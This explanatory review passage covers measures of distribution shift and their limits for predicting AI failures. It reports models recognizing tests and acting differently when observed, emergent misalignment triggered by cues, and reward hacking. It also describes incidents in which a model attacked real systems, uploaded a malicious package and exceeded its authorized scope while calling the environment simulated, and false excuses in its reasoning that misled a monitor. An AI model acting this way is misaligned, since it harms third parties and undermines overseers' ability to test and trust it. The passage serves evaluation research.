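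A small distance is much weaker evidence of safety. When a new input is close to the training data in a model's activations, the model will probably treat the two alike, which is reassuring only if it learned the right rule. The image classifier placed dogs among the cats, so their distance from the training data was small even though it had no way to label them correctly. The coding assistant's overnight task may also be close to the training data. If so, a company that tested only its most distant prompts would leave that task out.

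## Distances between whole datasets as predictors of failure

A company needs a single score comparing two whole datasets, rather than a distance for each prompt, to tell whether this year's users differ from those whose prompts it trained on. Researchers usually borrow such scores from other tasks, such as judging machine translation. Seegmiller and Preum applied four of them to real prompts and also measured how much worse models did, so their data can be used to test whether the scores predict that decline.

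### Four ways to compare two collections

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed their measure to compare a language model's writing with human writing. For prompts, let P be the training collection and Q the later one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn every text into an embedding.
2. Sort the embeddings from both collections into shared clusters.
3. Count what share of each collection falls into each cluster.
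4. Compare the two lists of shares.

A common way to compare them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(Q|P) = Σ Q(j) log(Q(j) / P(j)), where j runs over the clusters. It becomes infinite if some cluster contains texts from Q and none from P. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each collection with a mixture of both, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a point

(exp(−c KL(Q|R)), exp(−c KL(P|R))),

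and MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. Identical collections score 1, and a lower score means more shift.

Suppose half the training prompts ask for code and half for essays, while half the new ones ask for code and half for translations. With λ = ½, the mixture is 50% code, 25% essays and 25% translations. Each set's divergence from the mixture is 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, so with c = 1 the point is (0.71, 0.71). Raising c from 1 to 5 lowers the score for two collections with no cluster in common from 0.5 to 0.004, so a MAUVE value means little without the settings that produced it.

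MAUVE detects changes in the mix of clusters but not changes within a cluster. Pillutla and colleagues originally validated it for evaluating machine-written text, where its scores agreed with people's judgments and reflected known effects of model size and text length. Forecasting failures on new prompts is a different use and needs separate evidence.

The Δ-score, which Seegmiller and Preum introduced in 2023, starts from a text's depth, meaning how representative it is of a collection. If X is a random training prompt, Y a random new prompt and D(·, P) the depth within the training collection, then

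Δ = Pr[D(X, P) ≤ D(Y, P)].

A Δ of 0.5 means no shift. At 0.37, the new prompt is at least as representative as the training prompt in only 37% of pairs. Δ can miss a change in the mix of topics. If half the training prompts are about cooking and half about gardening, and the new ones are all about gardening, the new ones may be just as representative as before. Δ would then stay near 0.5 while MAUVE fell.

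Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned a model on the training prompts and computed its perplexity on the new prompts. Odd spelling raises perplexity, and exposure to similar text in pretraining lowers it, even if the fine-tuning data contained none.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts how many sequences of one to four words in one collection also occur in the other. Paraphrasing lowers the score even though the meaning stays the same, and a template shared by many prompts raises it.

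### 192 shifts in real prompts

In a framework they call LENS, Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept 479,000 English prompts with the models' responses, and built 192 settings in which the training and test prompts came from different sources:

- **Time (64 settings).** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal groups, which they call months, and tested models on a later month than any in their training data.
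- **User group (56 settings).** They divided users into eight groups by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Place (72 settings).** They used nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris, Tokyo and Krasnodar Krai.

Fine-tuning three base models on each of the 27 resulting training collections produced 81 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In every setting, GPT-4o judged whether the model or a reference model responded better to each of 100 test prompts. The reference model had the same base and the same amount of training data, but its data came from the source of the test prompts. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the reference model won.

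| Axis | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Loss rate | Win rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose about 42% of comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% means that the shift over time did only modest damage. The average loss of 73% that Seegmiller and Preum emphasize combines this small effect with two much larger ones. They compared random samples of prompts to learn how much shift to expect by chance, but did not measure a similar baseline for the loss rate. They could have done so by comparing two models trained on different random samples.

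The losses between user groups and between places are surprisingly large for models with the same base and training procedure. The reference models must have gained something specific to the source. Every group was paired with every other in both directions, so if better data explained the losses, models trained on it would have won in one direction, but models almost never won in either. The reference models may have benefited from near copies of test prompts in their training data, because high-volume users often sent the same template with different contents, and removing duplicate prompts doesn't remove these variants. The data from a place may also partly reflect a few prolific users. Two of the published prompts from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and two from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed story".

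### Testing the measures against the losses

Within an axis, the loss rate tends to rise with the shift that MAUVE measures. On the time axis, both grew as the training and test months got further apart. On the place axis, the model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on California had an unusually high MAUVE of 0.54, meaning a smaller shift, and lost 77% of comparisons, compared with an average of 88%.

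The relation between MAUVE score and loss rate does not hold across axes. Time and user group have similar MAUVE scores, 0.54 and 0.61, but the loss rate is almost twice as high for user groups, even though their higher score indicates slightly less shift. The Tokyo model's score of 0.54 equals the average for time, yet its loss rate is 33 points higher. A company that had learned from past months that a MAUVE score of 0.54 was tolerable could badly underestimate the loss rate for a new group of users.

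All four measures rank the axes in the same order, with the most shift between places, less over time and the least between user groups, but time ranks last by loss rate. Perplexity puts user groups slightly below random samples, and Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models' pretraining made the new prompts unsurprising. BLEU counts words and MAUVE clusters embeddings, so their agreement would look like convergent evidence in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. They may well agree because both measure how much the text differs, but the size of that difference doesn't seem to determine the loss. The Δ-score also depends on which model's activations are used. For the same prompts over time, it was 0.496 with Llama3-8B, which is almost no shift, and 0.405 with Qwen2.5-14B.

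The low losses over time could also result from how the reference models on that axis were trained. They learned from all months up to and including the test month, so they shared some training months with the models they were compared with. For example, if a model trained on months 0 to 2 is tested on month 5, its reference model learned from months 0 to 5. About half of the reference model's 10,000 examples come from months 0 to 2, and only about 1,700 come from month 5. For user groups, all 10,000 examples come from the group that supplied the test prompts. This design would shrink the gap on the time axis even if a new month were as disruptive as a new user group. A researcher could test this by training the time reference models on the test month alone. Without that experiment, we can't conclude from the table that MAUVE puts time and user groups in the wrong order.

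The comparison between user groups and places avoids this problem because both kinds of reference model learned only from the source of the test prompts. MAUVE falls from 0.61 to 0.05, which suggests a far larger shift, but the loss rate rises by only one point. This is weaker evidence against MAUVE as a common scale than it seems, because a loss rate of 87% leaves little room for a further rise and the place models had about half as many training examples as the user group models.

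The study also measured the wrong outcome for claims about alignment. GPT-4o judged which response followed the user's instructions better, considering qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail. Seegmiller and Preum started from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, so the test contained few requests that a model ought to refuse. A model that lost 88% of these comparisons might be just as honest and careful as the model it lost to.

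### What a correlation with loss can establish

A measure that predicted loss rates across many kinds of shift would have predictive validity, and a company could use it to decide when to repeat its tests. Claiming that the measure captures the shift that matters requires more evidence. When datasets are compared over time, anything else that changed steadily between 2023 and 2024 would also correlate with the loss rate. For instance, Seegmiller and Preum noticed that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions. Comparing settings with the same time gap but different MAUVE scores would show whether MAUVE predicts the loss rate independently of elapsed time.

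A correlation can also be too weak to support the explanation researchers give for it. *SIFT* (2026) studies detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer. The researchers altered the reasoning in ways meant to preserve the correct verdict and recorded when a detector's verdict flipped. Flips correlated 0.234 with the change in semantic content and 0.187 with lexical overlap, and the paper calls semantic and lexical changes the "actual drivers" of the instability. But the stronger correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation. A large change in meaning could also indicate that an alteration changed the correct verdict, in which case the flip may have been correct.

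### Forecasts from the content of the training data

MAUVE and BLEU compare datasets in the same way, whatever failure one wants to predict. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a forecaster that takes a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a specific alignment failure, such as sycophancy, and estimates the probability that the fine-tuning will make that failure more common. They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. They counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and, as a useful control, larger than the drift they would expect in that model after harmless fine-tuning.

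The forecaster combines four signals in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several numbers into a probability:

- how often earlier fine-tuning runs had produced this failure
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model toward it, according to language models that inspect the data
- the highest such score for any of the 16 failures, as a sign of how broadly the data corrupt a model
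- how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer

The test had 426 cases, all with stronger models and different datasets than those used to fit the forecaster. The forecaster's AUROC was 0.801, while leading language models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability reached 0.48 to 0.65. Across 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the forecaster's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. Chen, Lee and colleagues attribute this spread to quirks of particular combinations of model and dataset.

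They also computed the AUROC separately within each failure and within each dataset, for versions of the forecaster fitted on slightly less data.

| Signals used | All cases | Within one failure | Within one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of the failure | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Past frequency and the model's existing rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

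The past frequency alone reaches 0.713 because some failures are much more common than others. For any one failure, it gives every dataset the same forecast, so its AUROC is exactly chance and it can't help a developer choose between datasets, as a forecast based on reading the data can. A predictor can therefore do well on pooled results without being able to compare datasets at all. LENS has the opposite pattern, with the relation appearing within an axis but not between axes.

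Only the fourth signal depends on the target model, and it adds little, so Chen, Lee and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly estimating how hazardous a dataset is.

It is also unclear whether the forecasts carry over from multiple-choice questions to conversations. The researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary training conversations, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. Automated audits of up to 30 turns scored the model from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. The average score rose by 0.09 after this training and by 0.13 after training on all 1,000 conversations, but the researchers could not distinguish the difference between these increases from zero. Even on the multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning increased misalignment less when they removed the same number of conversations at random than when they removed the suspicious ones.

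### Comparing how a model computes its answers

Another approach looks for changes in the computation a model performs. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, worked with image classifiers and a dataset called PACS, which shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each kind of object and each style, they extracted a circuit, the sparse part of the network that produces the classification. Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

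(1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij.

The first term is high if the network recognizes a dog the same way in photographs and paintings. The second is high if it uses similar circuits for dogs and horses. If same-class similarities average 0.75 and different-class similarities average 0.25, the score is 0.5.

Researchers trained 48 classifiers, each on three of four styles, and tested each one on the remaining style. They then checked how well each measure ranked the classifiers by accuracy on the new style.

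| Measure | Spearman correlation with accuracy on the new style |
|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on held-back images in the training styles | 0.73 |
| CKA (similarity of activations) | 0.58 |
| MMD (distance between distributions) | 0.27 |
| SVCCA (similarity of activations) | 0.23 |
| HΔH distance | 0.15 |
| RSA (similarity of activations) | 0.14 |

The HΔH distance appears in Ben-David and colleagues' error bound, where a large value allows for errors but does not cause them. Banerjee and colleagues explain that distances between distributions cannot distinguish a harmless change of background from a change in the features a classifier depends on. On one type of network, the Circuit Alignment Score reached 0.91 and two other circuit-based methods reached 0.89 and 0.98, but those two need unlabeled images from the new style.

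The circuit score ranks models facing the same shift, while MAUVE, as used in LENS, is meant to predict which shifts will hurt a given model. The score also needs training data from several known styles. With only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. The method currently works for classifiers with a limited number of classes, which might suit a monitor that sorts requests into safe and unsafe. An assistant that writes open-ended answers has no such classes, and accuracy on sketches doesn't show whether a circuit score would detect a change in the assistant's honesty.

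### When accuracy rises on both sides

In the same experiment, accuracy on familiar styles predicted accuracy on a new style fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. Researchers have found this pattern on many benchmarks and call it "accuracy on the line", because plotting each model's two accuracies gives points close to a rising line. The pattern seems to suggest that developers can improve robustness just by improving ordinary performance.

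Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern is a reason to doubt the benchmarks. A model may rely on a spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand that learns to label any animal on grass a cow. The invented figures below compare such a model with one that uses only the animal's shape.

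| Model | Familiar photos | New photos, usual backgrounds | New photos, backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Uses shape and background | 95% | 90% | 55% |

On new photos with the usual backgrounds, the model that relies on grass is again more accurate, and accuracy stays on the line. It does worse than the other model only when the backgrounds are swapped, even though it is more accurate on familiar photos. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They also audit leading benchmarks and find that most still show the line. A method that removes spurious features could look useless or even harmful on these benchmarks, because the features still help there. The researchers recommend looking for natural events that break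 old correlations, such as a pandemic.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives conditions for a simple linear classifier: the classifier gives some weight to irrelevant features, the shift moves those features in a harmful direction, and the inputs lie close enough to the decision boundary for this to matter. Suppose two irrelevant features each have a weight of 1. For inputs that should get a high score, a shift of (−2, −2) is harmful because it lowers the score by 4, while a shift of (2, 2) raises it by 4. A distance between the average inputs before and after the shift is the same in both cases because it measures the size of the shift but not its direction.

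A benchmark's average can also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of related examples on which accuracy on the line fails. They found groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 86% on one half of a test set but lowers it from 60% to 52% on the other. The average rises from 65% to 69%, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the new model is more robust.

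Methods that predict accuracy without labels have trouble with the same shifts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested many such methods and found that they failed on datasets whose subgroups involve a strong spurious correlation. On subgroups made from single categories of PACS, which lack such correlations, the methods no longer failed, and average rank correlations with true accuracy were between 0.64 and 0.79. A predictor that works well when artistic style changes, as in PACS, may therefore fail to detect that a model has learned a shortcut.

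## Context cues and tests the model can recognize

An image classifier can rely on a background of grass or sand, but a language model's behavior can depend on a much smaller cue, such as a formatting instruction or a hint that the conversation is a test. Such a cue may add only a few words to a prompt from a familiar source, so length, source and embedding distance are poor ways to detect it.

### Misbehavior that appears only with a cue

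*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three methods for preventing emergent misalignment. With each method, a model could behave well on standard tests but still misbehave on prompts that resembled its training data.

In one method, the researchers diluted the harmful data (insecure code) with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They asked the models the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment research, then asked them again with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

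| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The instruction has fewer than 20 words. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same prompts before fine-tuning, so the instruction doesn't cause the misbehavior by itself. It makes a question look more like the insecure code, which fits the finding that emergent misalignment is strongest close to the harmful examples. But a developer can measure how close a prompt is to those examples only after identifying which training examples are harmful.

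The subject of a question can also be a cue. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisonous fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and never to a user bored on a road trip.

Training on good examples after the harmful ones worked better. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was about ten times higher but still low, at 0.41%.

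*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in training tasks to earn reward without doing the tasks as intended. The models had also become misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acts as an agent. A developer who tested these models only on longer chats, or on chats from a different dataset, could easily have concluded that the safety training had worked.

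The remaining method, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the harmful training examples that makes the behavior seem acceptable or expected. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that lead GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona when a question includes a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the fine-tuned models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. The researchers trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models they analyzed.

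Some models also adopted the persona when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that shares several words with the inoculation prompt but means the opposite. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back, so it is hard to predict which cues will matter.

Inoculation may work better in ordinary training than in these experiments. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately. In one comparison, when given the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. In a DeepSeek model, including written reasoning in the training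 data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

### Harmless examples with harmful effects elsewhere

Removing harmful examples from the training data does not rule out failures of this kind. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on datasets of about 1,000 examples each, with answers that were appropriate in their own context. The answers in one dataset recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, those in another recommended keeping or sharing research data, and those in a third factually described dangerous actions, such as animals jumping from cliffs. They then asked the models 1,000 questions per dataset for which the same behavior would be wrong. These questions were about fairness at work, the privacy of app users and people's physical safety, respectively.

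The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from one of the models, Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After animal breeding | After data sharing | After dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6 | **29.2** | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 3.6 | **15.3** | 3.1 |
| Physical safety | 6.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 | **17.0** |
| Standard emergent misalignment questions | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
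| Harmless questions that sound unsafe | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The general tests in the last two rows barely detect the failures. Adding even 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 on data sharing did not prevent the failures. Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment on privacy back to its original level.

These results raise a problem for using embedding distance as a proxy for distribution shift. In the original models' activations, the questions that later got bad answers were almost as similar to the training questions as the training questions were to one another. A detector that flags distant inputs would therefore tend to miss them. When Bakman and colleagues reduced this similarity during fine-tuning by subtracting the average activation of the test questions, misalignment fell in most settings. This suggests that the similarity helped cause the failures.

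The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably made the effect larger. Paraphrasing the privacy questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it. They also found a smaller effect with Dolly, a public dataset. Fine-tuning on 391 Dolly examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire, produced more unfair choices between job applicants than fine-tuning on 391 random examples from Dolly.

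### How researchers measure test recognition

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model has this ability and acts on it, the fact that Q is a test becomes a difference between Q and D. The model may then behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, May 2025) reports the first systematic measurements of how well models recognize tests. Nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The best model still scored below a simple human baseline (*Xeno-Interpretability*, 2026).

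*EvalDetectBench* updates this method. A judge model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation has a practical purpose or exists to assess the model. If v_k is 1 when the answer to question k indicates a test and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score is

P(eval) = (v₁ + … + v_K) / K.

Twelve judges scored 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Four "test" answers out of five, for example, gave a score of 0.8. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

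Part of the score depends on which model wrote the conversation, which has nothing to do with testing. This accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all the judges rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Such construct-irrelevant variance can change which judge looks most aware. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never said "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but it usually did when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. These answers could be consistent because a benchmark can contain a practical task, so "this is a test" may combine several judgments.

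Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures what it can recognize when prompted, but it may never consider the question otherwise. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound, provided that the model answers honestly and the question doesn't change its judgment. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives a lower bound. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

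Researchers can also look in a model's activations for a difference between test prompts and real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe separated the two in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

### What developers report

Developers publish a system card with each major model describing how they tested it. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests from its card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests placed the model in extreme situations that invited blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The company explained that the model had often mentioned being tested and probably recognized the scenarios even when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

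The 2026 system cards describe a growing problem with uncertain effects. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behavior had so far been modest. The card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of test recognition and of reasoning about grading, and says the model does not always put either into words. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. If a model can control its written reasoning, the absence of any mention of a test is even weaker evidence that the model hasn't noticed it.

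A raw count of how often a model mentions being tested also needs a baseline, because models sometimes mention tests in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, except in a test of jailbreaks, Beam mentioned being tested about as often in the safety evaluations as in real traffic.

OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may respect limits more reliably, or it may have recognized the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings and that readers should consider that result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The card also separates "metagaming", reasoning about grading or monitoring, from "oversight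 gaming", acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Only oversight gaming makes a score misleading, but OpenAI measures both from the model's written reasoning, so it can miss reasoning the model doesn't write down.

### Realism scores as shift proxies

If models can recognize tests, an obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Researchers often measure progress by a realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model rates a simulated transcript as more realistic than a real one. The rate is about 50% if the judge can't tell them apart. The win rate is a shift proxy, but it compares the test distribution Q with real use, D, while length, source and embedding distance compare Q with the training data.

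Testing whether judges can tell simulated transcripts from real ones has confounds. For instance, simulated transcripts may be shorter. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) repeated its comparison with matched lengths, and judges still couldn't distinguish the simulated coding sessions from the real ones, though each comparison used only ten sessions. The study also made sure that 10 of its 30 real sessions contained misbehavior, because otherwise judges could have identified the simulated sessions by misbehavior alone.

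Realism ratings can also depend on the judge. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the model under test helped refine the simulations and then judged how realistic they were, so the measured gains in realism might have reflected its own quirks. The gains remained when Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged each other's transcripts. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this result is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, because two large language models are similar methods of measurement.

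Models may recognize some tests no matter how well researchers simulate the environment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the environment from cues in the task. Many serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to a model, so a well-informed model could suspect a test from the task alone.

A classifier that separates tests from real use may also rely on features that the model under test ignores. For example, benchmark questions tend to have a standard layout that real requests usually lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied format and context independently in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that ordinary probes for evaluation awareness may mostly track format. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that a direction built to contain no information about testing still recovered much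 of the published probes' scores. The wording of the prompts used to build a probe also determined whether awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites Devbunova's finding that probes trained on pairs with format held constant still detect a signal of context.

To find out whether a model uses such a signal, researchers have to change the signal and watch the behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes an experiment in which removing explicit reasoning about being tested could make models take more covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested or monitored made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power seeking. If that is right, the same realism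 score could matter much more for a test of misuse than for a test of deception.

### Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic discovered four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, treated the cases known at the time mainly as operational failures, since the models had often called their surroundings simulated. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless.

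In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. It repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation. Anthropic later showed the output of each of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly judged only about 1% that way during the incident.

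The copies did roughly what a judge does in *EvalDetectBench*, and they had the same weights as the model being tested. Their verdicts still differed completely from what the model wrote during its task. A high realism score therefore doesn't establish that a model will treat the situation as real while acting in it.

Further experiments suggest that Mythos 5's stated view of the situation may not have mattered much either. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time in both conditions. It gave up that route completely only when a line of output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet. Even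 then, in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and assumed it was part of the exercise. The table shows how often the model kept acting against the company after researchers added different kinds of evidence.

| Added evidence | Continued to act |
|---|---|
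| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Permission was the cue that affected this model's behavior, so a more realistic test would have changed little unless it also varied who had authorized what.

An internal research model did respond to realism, though weakly. In the original incident, it stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one. When they started its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, it always stopped. There is less evidence for the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model never called its surroundings simulated,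 but it usually assumed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise.

The biased reasoning also misled a monitor. One of Anthropic's offline monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. The monitor had evidently accepted the written claim that everything was simulated. Testing such a monitor on longer transcripts or new datasets would not reveal this weakness unless some of those transcripts contained false but plausible excuses.

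Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since built simulated versions. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The results therefore can't establish what the newer models would do if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

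### Recognition or training format

Some failures that look like test recognition may be ordinary generalization from the formats a model was trained on. The models that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied had received safety training on chats, so they may not have learned to behave safely as agents. That could happen without their recognizing a test. The Python instruction is likewise a cue about training data, and it doesn't make a prompt look more like real use.

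Ordinary generalization may also have contributed to the cybersecurity incidents. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which could bias a model toward concluding that it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website or application was simulated, which was true in those episodes. Anthropic has not identified a definite root cause, and the rate of such excuses fell during training. But training on more environments that taught appropriate limits reduced biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, a version of Mythos 5 trained this way averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

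The usual comparison between a chat test and real work as an agent cannot separate the two explanations because format and realism change together. Researchers would need to vary format and realism independently while keeping the underlying task the same. The misbehavior rates below are invented.

| Version of the task | If the model behaves well because it recognizes tests | If safety training covered only chats |
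|---|---|---|
| Chat, looks like a test | 2% | 2% |
| Chat, looks like real use | 30% | 2% |
| Agent, looks like a test | 2% | 30% |
| Agent, looks like real use | 30% | 30% |

Only the middle two rows differ between the two explanations. If a model behaves worse when it takes a situation for a simulation, as Mythos 5.1 seems to, recognition would have the opposite effect, but that effect would still show up as a difference between versions with the same format.

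Such an experiment needs a manipulation check, because adding realistic details may not change whether the model concludes it is being tested. The model's written statements are an imperfect check. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, an interpretability tool's description of its activations indicated a real one. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive because the tool's descriptions can contain fabricated details. Researchers could also suppress the internal representation of being tested and compare the result with an equally large change in a random direction. If only the suppression changes behavior, and the model remains equally competent, recognition of the test probably influenced the original behavior.

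A training experiment would test the other explanation, that the safety training lacked examples in the agent format. Researchers could train one copy of the model on safety examples in that format and another on the same number of additional chats, then test both on agent tasks that resemble real use. If only the first copy improves, and both still recognize tests equally well, the missing format is the better explanation.

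Both causes can affect the same model, as can others largely unrelated to them. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed the reminder. The reminder and the internet connection were the same in both cases, but in the second the model had resumed its attack during those three turns.

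## How to validate a measure of shift

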